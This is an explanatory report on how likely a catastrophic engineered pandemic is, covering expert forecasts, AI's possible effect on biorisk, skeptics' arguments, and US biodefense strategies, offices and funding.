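# How Seriously Governments Take the Risk of a Catastrophic Engineered Pandemic, and What They Spend on It

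## What a catastrophic engineered pandemic is, and how to judge a government's response

An engineered pandemic is one that begins with a pathogen, a disease-causing microbe, that people have deliberately altered. The release could be an attack or an accident, such as when a laboratory worker is infected and then goes home. Nobody has shown that any past pandemic began with an altered pathogen. Governments still plan for one because microbes are becoming easier and cheaper to modify, and because an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any outbreak in living memory.

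Specialists class the worst engineered pandemics as global catastrophic biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research center that studies epidemics and biological attacks, wrote the usual definition in 2017. ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name* quotes it in full. The term covers events in which biological agents of any origin could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even by acting together. The Center set no minimum death toll. It considered lasting damage to economies and political order as well as to health, and many pandemics fall short of that standard, including the 2009 influenza pandemic, which spread worldwide.

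The missing number drew criticism. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, agreed that deaths alone are a poor measure, because an illness that disables people for years could do more damage than one that kills quickly. But they wanted more specific definitions of a catastrophic outcome, and they doubted that the event has to be sudden, since several smaller outbreaks in succession could add up to a catastrophe. With a vague definition, a health ministry can say it prepares for catastrophic pandemics when it has in mind a bad influenza season. Writers who need a figure supply their own. *No Place to Hide*, a study of how well different regions would withstand global disasters, puts direct deaths in the tens to hundreds of millions or more. The forecasting tournament behind the estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* sets the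 threshold at a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today.

### Three origins

An outbreak can start naturally, by accident, or through a deliberate release. Natural outbreaks usually begin when a microbe passes from animals to people, and accidental ones most often begin in a laboratory. The US government's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) uses the same three categories for biological threats. "Engineered" describes the microbe, not how it got out, so an engineered pandemic could begin with either a laboratory accident or an attack. An attacker could also use an unaltered microbe.

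Both accidental and deliberate releases have happened before. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, who worked at Birmingham Medical School in England. She was the last person recorded to die of the disease, which had vanished from nature a year earlier. *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues in a World Bank volume, notes that how the virus reached her is still uncertain. During the Second World War, Japan's military built biological weapons and used them in China, killing at least tens of thousands of people. Neither case involved an engineered microbe or caused a pandemic. The closest recorded event to a man-made pandemic is probably the influenza of 1977, when a strain that had circulated in the 1950s reappeared. The leading explanations are a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial that went wrong. The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. In a 2024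 survey, most experts thought a natural origin likely, while about a fifth put the odds of some other origin above one half.

This record is a weak guide to the future. Williams and colleagues are sure that the known cases undercount the true number, because laboratories and states have strong reasons to hide their part in an outbreak. Most laboratory infections lead to no epidemic and most bioterrorist attacks kill nobody, so nearly all of the danger lies in rare events that barely appear in the record.

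Natural pathogens have done almost all the killing so far, but Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) argue in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* that a human-caused event with an engineered pathogen is more likely to reach catastrophic scale than a natural pandemic. People can produce combinations of virulence and contagiousness that nature would not reach by chance, and nobody knows the upper limit of the damage. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and ranks this risk among the world's most pressing problems, adds that evolution does not select viruses for deadliness. It says accidents seem more likely than attacks, because few people want to cause mass death, but attacks seem worse, because an attacker would aim for harm. It guesses that attacks are the greater danger overall, though it concedes that the data are scarce.

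### What governments do about it

The broadest term is biodefense. The US government's 2022 strategy defined it as action to counter biological threats, reduce the risks, and prepare for, respond to and recover from incidents of any origin, whether they affect people, animals, plants or the environment. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from the preparedness office of the US health department, lists disease surveillance, arms control, counterterrorism, vaccine development and recovery work as biodefense. Two biodefense budgets can therefore differ by billions depending on which activities their compilers counted.

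Biosafety measures, such as sealed ventilation systems, guard against accidental exposure to pathogens. Biosecurity measures, such as background checks on staff, guard against the theft or misuse of pathogens. Medical countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that a government develops or stockpiles for a health emergency. Synthesis screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

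### COVID-19 as a yardstick

COVID-19 is the most useful comparison. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Countries officially reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. The larger figure is a little under 0.3 percent of the world's population, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be more than thirty times as deadly. Yassif and colleagues judge that COVID-19 did not reach the scale of a global catastrophic biological event.

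Covid-19 still cost the United States alone an estimated $16.1 trillion, about 90 percent of a year's gross domestic product, according to *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020). *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) sets out the four parts of the calculation.

| Loss | Trillions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
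| Output | 7.59 | Gap between official growth projections from January and July 2020, summed to 2030 |
| Premature deaths | 4.38 | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each |
| Lasting illness | 2.57 | 3.2 million survivors of severe disease, a third of them impaired, each losing 35 percent of $7 million |
| Anxiety and depression | 1.58 | 79 million more adults with symptoms for one year, at $20,000 each |

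The $7 million is a value of a statistical life, the sum agencies use to value preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The figure is cautious, since US environmental and health policy often assumes $10 million.

The total is a forecast from October 2020. The table has 625,000 COVID-19 deaths, and the United States passed a million reported deaths in 2022, but output recovered faster than the official projection. The mental-health estimate is the least reliable, because it compares a 2019 survey with a different survey from July 2020. The total is still useful as an order of magnitude, and it shows that a pandemic well short of the worst case cost the United States roughly a year's income.

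To guide spending, economists multiply a loss of that size by its probability to get the expected loss. If a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 had a 1 percent chance of striking in any given year (a round number used only for illustration), the expected loss to the United States would be about $160 billion a year. For engineered pandemics, both factors are uncertain. The harm could be many times greater than that of COVID-19, and forecasters' estimates of the probability differ widely.

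### Four tests of seriousness

Statements of concern cost nothing, so a judgement about a government has to rest on things that are harder to fake. Four tests are useful:

1. The risk appears in official assessments.
2. Someone with authority is responsible for it.
3. Binding rules exist.
4. Money is steady and in proportion to the expected loss.

Official recognition is the easiest of these to obtain. In December 2022 the US Congress added definitions of global catastrophic risk and existential risk to *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the federal code, and listed severe global pandemics alongside nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. It also ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on such risks within a year and every ten years after that. This is real recognition, but a ten-year interval suits asteroid risk better than biotechnology, which changes much faster.

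Responsibility means a named official with staff, access to the head of government and some power over other departments. The same law has the secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency consult the designees of sixteen groups of officials, from the National Security Advisor to the administrator of NASA. Such broad consultation can produce a document, but it gives nobody the power to act on it. Offices can also decline while the documents remain in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes an administration reviving biosecurity work years after it had cut the departments responsible. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was still urging the president to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies.

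Rules are binding when laboratories, companies or agencies must obey them and someone checks. Such rules are scarce. By 2022, laboratories of the highest containment level, which handle pathogens that cause life-threatening disease with little or no treatment, existed in 26 countries. Williams and colleagues report that the Global Health Security Index, a comparison of countries' defenses against outbreaks, found regulations for overseeing especially dangerous or easily misused research in only six of them. The index relies on public information, so it may miss unpublished rules, but these are unlikely to account for all twenty countries where it found none.

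Of the two conditions that funding has to meet, governments most often fail at steadiness. In the United States, the president requests a sum and Congress enacts a different one. After a disaster, Congress may add supplemental funding, which is emergency money outside the yearly budget. A huge supplemental in a pandemic year is a poor guide to what the country would spend in a quiet one. In 2022 the US government wrote that the "cycle of panic and neglect" in financing had to end, but it made its own plan subject to the availability of appropriations. That is standard legal wording, and no president could have promised more, because Congress controls the money.

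A government can easily pass one test and fail another, because the tests place different demands on different people. Analysts can write an assessment without making anyone worse off. An office needs a leader's continuing attention. Rules burden laboratories and firms, which object, and money has to come out of somebody else's budget. The gap between tests can be wide. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans developing and possessing such weapons, is binding law for its member states, yet Yassif and colleagues found it running on $1.5 million a year, with three full-time staff and no system for verifying compliance.

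Spending on ordinary outbreaks is an especially poor measure of how seriously a government takes the worst ones. 80,000 Hours cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion on preventing and containing disease outbreaks, but says that work aimed at the most catastrophic pandemics remains neglected. 80,000 Hours recruits people into the field, but its reasoning holds up. The American definition of biodefense includes African swine fever and a fungus that attacks wheat. The labels governments give their spending are no more reliable. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* that health officials and drug company executives at the World Health Summit in October 2026 asked governments to rename pandemic preparedness "biodefence" so that it would count as a security asset. A biodefence budget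 could then grow on paper without any new measure against an engineered pathogen.

Ordinary preparedness, such as disease surveillance and vaccine factories, helps against microbes of any origin until an outbreak overwhelms it. Spending on synthesis screening, or on protective equipment for the workers who keep power and water running, is better evidence of concern, because it makes little sense unless a government is worried about misuse or a very large event.

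### Cheap precautions and large programs

Measures against engineered pandemics fall into two groups that need different arguments. Low-cost precautions are rules, offices or small programs that cost from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars a year, such as synthesis screening rules or a properly staffed treaty office. Major investments cost billions a year, as a national pathogen-detection network would.

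A government hardly needs to know the probability of a catastrophic engineered pandemic to justify a low-cost precaution. The danger only has to be credible, and the measure must not do more harm than good, so the serious objections are about the burden on research and whether the measure would work. Major investments compete with hospitals, schools and defense for money, and the case for them depends on how likely such a pandemic is and how much the program would reduce the odds or the damage. Analysts use break-even calculations to assess this.

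The plan that Cutler and Summers favored in 2020 illustrates the difference. They estimated that mass testing and contact tracing, at a total cost of about $100 billion, would return roughly thirty dollars for every dollar spent. The virus was already circulating, so the harm was certain. If a country instead had to pay for the same capacity every year in advance, with a 1 percent annual chance of needing it, the expected return would fall to about thirty cents per dollar. It would rise above a dollar only if the pandemic were much worse or the program much cheaper.

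A government may decline a major investment because it thinks a catastrophic engineered pandemic is unlikely. Neglecting cheap precautions is harder to excuse, and is better evidence of how seriously the government takes the risk.

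## How likely forecasters and scientists think one is

No catastrophic engineered pandemic has happened, so researchers have estimated the odds by polling experts, extrapolating from smaller attacks and accidents, and modeling the steps an attacker would have to complete. Most of this work is consistent with a roughly 1 to 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic will kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Estimates of the chance that one will cause human extinction differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

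### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most systematic attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict better, ran from June to October 2022. As Bridget Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organizers recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Fourteen of the experts specialized in biological risk. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams that debated each question and wrote down the best arguments for high and low figures, and then gave final answers. These were the median probabilities by 2100:

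| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Non-engineered pathogen does the same | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Non-engineered pathogen does the same | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
| Non-engineered pathogen does the same | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

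The figures for the 1 percent threshold deserve more trust than the rest because participants debated them for months. The organizers feared that written reasoning about the 10 percent and extinction questions would give somebody dangerous ideas, so they kept those questions out of the debate and put them in a separate survey without explanations. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final round of that survey, so the 1 percent chance of extinction is the median of seven estimates. Eight of the original fourteen experts were graduate students, and Williams cautions against treating the group as representative of the field.

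The teams based their estimates for natural pathogens on the historical record. Most put the rate of outbreaks that kill over 1 percent of humanity at about 0.3 percent a year, which would mean a 20 to 24 percent chance of one by 2100. They then cut that figure sharply, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. Engineered pathogens have no such record, and the teams disagreed about how hard it is to make one that is both deadly and contagious, and whether anyone who had one would use it. Many thought biological weapons a poor choice for a state because nobody can aim them. Others answered that a country without nuclear arms might want them as a deterrent, and that a few groups want mass death for its own sake.

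Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected no biological attack by 2050 that would kill more than 100,000 people, yet gave a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill about 80 million by 2100. Both can be true if most of the danger comes after 2050 or from accidents, but the same experts expected an average of only 0.5 laboratory escapes by 2050 that would kill at least 1,000 people. Williams suggests that some forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for each route, or may have considered routes the questions did not cover.

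Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, across all the threats in the tournament, neither camp materially changed the other's views over months of argument. This was despite participants having incentives to share their best arguments.

### Earlier estimates

The best-known single figure comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gives a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, this accounts for about three of the seventeen percentage points that Ord assigns to all existential risks together. Ord presents the number as a personal judgement. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*,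 he asks readers not to take his figures as precise, since they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude."

Ord's figure is close to one from an informal survey that Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a conference in Oxford in July 2008 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance that a natural one would.

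Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the survey as one of three ways to estimate the risk of extinction. They thought its answers were subjective and unreliable, and noted that nobody had tested the respondents' judgement beforehand, so they added two calculations based on data.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based one estimate on laboratory research with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They started from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's estimate of a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in American research of this kind starts a global pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000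 would end humanity, which gives an extinction risk of 16 to 800 in a billion each year.

The other calculation uses the death tolls of past terrorism and wars, in which each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the frequency by a roughly constant factor. For chemical and biological terrorism the factor is about three, so the share of attacks that kill more than N people is about N to the power of −0.5, or 0.000014 when N is five billion. Assuming one attack a year, and that one in ten attacks this deadly leads to extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million a year. The same method applied to wars gives 0.5 in a million a year.

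The last steps of both calculations are guesses. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary, and their terrorism figure comes from extending a pattern in small attacks to one that kills most of humanity. They also assume a fatal attack every year, but the record they cite has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of them fatal. Correcting for that would cut the terrorism estimate about fortyfold. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because it is based on past attacks and leaves out improving biotechnology, which they consider the main source of future danger.

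The estimate of laboratory-caused pandemics depends on fewer guesses and is more useful to a government. A yearly chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent adds up to about 2 to 55 percent over a century. Many such pandemics would fall far short of the 1 percent threshold, since Gryphon projects 4 million to 80 million deaths from an escaped natural influenza strain.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Much of the disagreement depends on which outcome is being forecast. In the tournament, biorisk experts gave a probability two and a half times as high as superforecasters did for a pathogen that kills over 1 percent of people, and a hundred times as high for extinction. Superforecasters evidently think even a terrible pandemic is very unlikely to end humanity. Estimates of "the risk of an engineered pandemic" can therefore vary enormously with the death toll they assume.

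The estimates also depend on who is asked. People who spend their careers on a danger often entered the field because they already thought it serious, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are not a random sample of scientists. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which ranks extinction risks among its priorities, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The experts may still be right, but because of this selection their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

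There is no track record for forecasts decades ahead that would show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be answered, and that the typical individual did no better than a rule that predicts no change. Accuracy on these short-run questions was unrelated to forecasters' views of the long-run risks. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. AI reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 percent, and experts at 8.6 percent.

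### What AI does to the odds

That error matters because AI is the main reason forecasters have raised their estimates since 2022. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might supply knowledge that an attacker lacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters in 2025. It asked about the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, far fewer than in a global catastrophe. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI came to match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

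Most participants thought AI would not pass the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already passed it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 percent, five times their baseline. But when the Institute questioned a different group after o3 passed, the median was still 0.3 percent. People seem to overestimate how much a test result will change their minds, so the 1.5 percent is better treated as a warning than as a measurement of the risk.

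In the same survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent a year if AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their leading models closed and resistant to manipulation and the law required synthesis screening. By these estimates, the safeguards would cancel about nine-tenths of the increase. That is a large effect for fairly cheap measures, but it assumes that the rules work as written and that capable models stay closed, and several developers publish theirs for anyone to run and modify.

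Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar numbers by a different method. Righetti multiplied estimates of the number of people who could make a dangerous virus, the share who would try, the share who would escape detection, and the chance that an attack would spread. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker was 0.15 percent (range 0.02 to 1.4 percent), rising to 1.0 percent (range 0.15 to 13 percent) if AI gave guidance on both laboratory work and planning. Eleven outside reviewers gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 percent for the two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the review, so the two projects are not fully independent checks on each other.

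Developers and governments have become more worried, though they do not say the danger has arrived. Righetti quotes a 2025 warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) covers a December 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that leading systems had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to complete a full design task. The article also covers a September 2026 report in which the AI company Anthropic flagged five cases of its Claude models being used for biological work with potential weapons uses. Anthropic did not claim that the users meant harm. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports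 that the following month Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, but added that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

Newer AI models have not shown a sudden jump in biological capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, presents independent tests that found OpenAI's latest flagship model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models. Tests are also becoming more like real laboratory work. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document includes a trial of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it could carry out alone. Turner, a data scientist with a long career in biodefense, argues in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that such scores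 do not yet amount to an estimate of real-world danger.

### The case that the risk is overstated

The doubters' best evidence is the history of attempts to make biological weapons, which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, describes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Teams lose this knowledge when they break up or when secrecy stops colleagues from talking. The Soviet Union spent decades on its program and employed tens of thousands of people, but it still needed experienced staff, as well as written instructions, to move a process from one site to another. Iraq's program produced only crude weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed with biological agents and turned to nerve gas. Doubters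 infer that an amateur with an internet connection should do worse than these organizations did.

This argument applies strongly to a lone amateur but less to other routes to a pandemic. Laboratory accidents happen to people who already have the skill. States can fund years of expert work, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that the Soviet program eventually developed agents that were more virulent and more resistant to treatment. Righetti's low baseline also accounts for the skill barrier by assuming that very few people could overcome it today.

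Researchers can test whether AI is lowering the skill barrier. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete basic tasks related to virus work. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the others could also use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 percent of the internet group finished the three core tasks, or about five people, compared with 5.2 percent of the AI group, or about four. The 77 forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent. After seeing the results, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 didn't change it. The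 median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

A null result among so few finishers cannot rule out a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. Many had failed because the AI gave them wrong advice, before their manual skill was tested. On one task, only 29 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the hands-on stage, or 41 percent, which is far above the headline figures, though the 29 may have been the more able participants. The 2026 models the researchers tried no longer made several of the mistakes. On written and computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI already do about four times as well as novices without it.

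The skill barrier is therefore real, but part of what looked like missing skill in 2025 was bad advice from AI models, which newer models give less often. Nobody has published a repeat of the full laboratory trial with 2026 models. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that if such a trial showed that AI gave novices a fivefold advantage, they would put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.7 percent. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that the evidence then available did not support the alarm about AI, and that claims of such a risk need a sound account of how the harm would occur and a good test of that account. That standard still holds, although the evidence has changed since 2024.

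Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that American officials and commentators had systematically exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism after 2001. He said they cited what terrorists might do in theory and overlooked how little terrorists had achieved. Al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan was rudimentary, and the evidence from the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, pointed to American biodefense laboratories. Leitenberg also feared that constant talk of the threat would interest people in biological weapons who had not thought of them before. Later data fit his account of the past. The 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015 that Gryphon Scientific listed caused one death in total.

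Such a record rules out a high probability but not a low one. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people were 6 percent, the chance of going fifty years without one would be about 1 in 20. At 1 percent a year it would be 61 percent, and at 0.3 percent it would be 86 percent. Almost every forecaster in this debate would therefore expect to have seen no large attacks. Leitenberg's point does count against anyone who calls mass-casualty bioterrorism likely or imminent, as officials with budgets to defend have a motive to do.

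The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the extinction estimates are poorly supported. Ord puts the risk by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones, and in *Exaggerating the risks part 13* Thorstad argues that Ord does not give enough support for a figure as high as 1 in 30. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's numbers are orders of magnitude lower, but Thorstad finds little credible support even for those. Extinction would be hard to bring about, because a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome both rare genetic resistance and every countermeasure. The closest human precedents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer are Native American peoples such as the Western Abenaki, who lost 98 percent of their population after contact with Europeans, but several diseases struck them at once and they had no immunity to any.

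Millett and Snyder-Beattie answer this kind of doubt by saying that "uncertainty is not cause for reassurance." Suppose somebody is 90 percent sure that the yearly risk is one in a million, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the lower figure, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the risk is higher. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10 percent needs a justification, and Thorstad says none has been given. Thorstad has the stronger argument on extinction. However, the criticism hardly affects the estimates for pandemics that kill 1 or 10 percent of humanity, and a government needs no view on extinction to prepare for those.

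### A range a policymaker could defend

A defensible estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people is 0.1 to 1 percent, with a central estimate of 0.2 or 0.3 percent. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a final estimate of 0.1 percent. The top of the range allows for AI that gives novices substantial help while safeguards lag behind.

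For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, the tournament medians of 4 and 10 percent by 2100 equal about 0.05 and 0.14 percent a year. Extending Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism pattern to 80 million deaths gives about 0.01 percent a year, a reasonable lower bound for a skeptic who still takes accidents and states seriously. The resulting range is 0.01 to 0.15 percent a year, or between 1 and 10 percent by 2100. A policymaker should not multiply these figures by the fivefold AI effect, because the tournament's forecasters were already supposed to allow for future technology, though they underestimated how fast AI would improve. Budget calculations should start from these rates, which are all lower than the round 1 percent a year used earlier to illustrate expected loss. For a pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, the tournament's estimate of 0.8 to 3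 percent by 2100 comes from a survey in which forecasters did not debate their answers, and a cautious official would extend the lower end to about 0.3 percent.

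## United States policy: strategies, offices and staff

Administrations of both parties have listed biological catastrophe among the country's dangers, so the United States easily passes the first test, official recognition. It does poorly on the second, whether someone with authority is responsible. At the end of the Biden administration, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological threats. At times after that, nobody there worked only on biosecurity, though by the summer of 2026 the White House had brought back two specialists.

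### Strategies and official assessments

A bipartisan panel recommended a national biodefense strategy in 2015, Congress ordered one in December 2016, and the first Trump administration released it in September 2018. In his *Statement on the National Biodefense Strategy*, Trump (2018) said the strategy and an accompanying presidential memorandum "represent a new direction in the Nation's defense against biological threats."

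The strategy was new mainly in its scope. According to *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, it put attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks under the same five goals: assessing threats, preventing them, preparing, responding and recovering. More than 240 activities came under those goals. Officials from three of the eight agencies involved told GAO that the government had never before catalogued its biodefense work, and the gaps in it, across all three kinds of threat.

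The Biden administration issued a new version of the national biodefense strategy in October 2022 and kept its broad scope. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that it called for better detection, tighter laboratory security, measures to stop bioterrorism, and help for critical infrastructure and supply chains to withstand an outbreak. Its targets included a vaccine within 100 days and enough doses for the whole country within 130 days. Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to carry it out, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration releases national biodefense strategy* (2022).

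Neither strategy has a separate goal for engineered pandemics. The 2018 definition of a biothreat covers every source of major catastrophic risk, so it groups altered pathogens with Ebola and crop disease. A general plan can still help, since the 100-day target matters most for a pathogen so new that no stockpile could contain a remedy. But a department can do a great deal under such a strategy without addressing microbes more dangerous than nature would produce.

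The December 2022 law that defined global catastrophic risk also required a federal assessment of it. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. It covered six dangers, including severe pandemics, whether natural or the product of synthetic biology. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

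GAO cites a 2019 State Department report which found that China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria were still doing biological weapons work or research that could support it. The policy website The Republic of Agora (2026) points out that several administrations have documented such programs while American preparedness has declined. These findings are evidence that officials worry about biological weapons, but weaker evidence that they worry about a catastrophic pandemic, because some classic biological weapons, such as anthrax, do not spread from person to person.

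The 2026 documents have the same military emphasis. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, lists countering biological weapons last among five priorities for defending the homeland, after borders, nuclear forces, missile defense and protection against cyberattacks and espionage. It treats American leadership in biotechnology as one way to counter them. Tucker (2026), in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*, reports that the Army's new biological defense strategy aims for soldiers to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035. That plan is meant to keep an army in the field and would do little for civilians.

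Neither document replaces the national biodefense strategy, and no successor to the 2022 version had appeared by the start of December. The government's main plan for a biological catastrophe therefore still dates from the previous administration, whose pandemic policies the White House calls damaging.

### Who can direct agencies and money

The 2018 memorandum was meant to settle who was in charge. Senior officials told The Washington Times (2018) that Trump thought it was unclear who would be accountable if an attack came. The memorandum made the health secretary chair of a Biodefense Steering Committee, whose other members were the attorney general, the secretaries of state, defense, agriculture, homeland security and veterans affairs, and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The president's national security adviser continued to lead on policy.

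The committee's main tool was an inventory, for which each agency had to report all its biodefense programs. A coordination team in the health department would look for gaps and duplication, and the agencies would then agree each year on joint guidance for their budget requests. Officials generally told GAO that they thought the approach was well designed.

GAO criticized the agencies for having no documented method for analyzing the inventory data and no guidance on how to count the laboratories, hospitals and other resources that belong to states, cities and companies. Officials were unsure how the government would decide to move resources between agencies to close a gap. The health department pointed to existing procedures for decisions between agencies, but GAO found that these did not establish who would make or enforce joint decisions.

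Suppose the inventory showed two departments paying for similar pathogen sensors while nobody paid for protective equipment for power-plant workers. The health secretary could raise this in the committee but could not take money from the defense secretary, who has equal rank and a separate appropriation from Congress. Only the president, or budget officials acting for the president, could settle the matter in the annual budget request, and Congress could ignore that request.

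GAO had been asking since 2011 for a biodefense leader with enough time, authority and resources to do the job. On February 19, 2020, three weeks before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic, it published an audit with four recommendations, and the health department accepted all of them.

Biden changed the arrangement in 2022 with National Security Memorandum-15, which gave oversight to the national security adviser, required departments to prioritize biodefense in their budgets, and directed the intelligence agencies to track evolving biological threats. This partly met GAO's objection, because the adviser works closely with the president and can call departments together. But the adviser does not control their budgets and also has to deal with wars and other crises.

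In the same year, Congress created a second center of responsibility through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which required the White House to set up an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the departments. Despite this legal mandate, the office lost all its staff within six months of the next presidential inauguration.

### How the White House lost its specialists

This had happened before on a smaller scale. In May 2018 Tim Ziemer, who led global health security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign and security policy staff, left abruptly in a reorganization. According to The Scientist, Beth Cameron, who had held a similar post under Obama, told the press it was unclear who at the White House would now be in charge in a pandemic. The first national biodefense strategy came out four months later.

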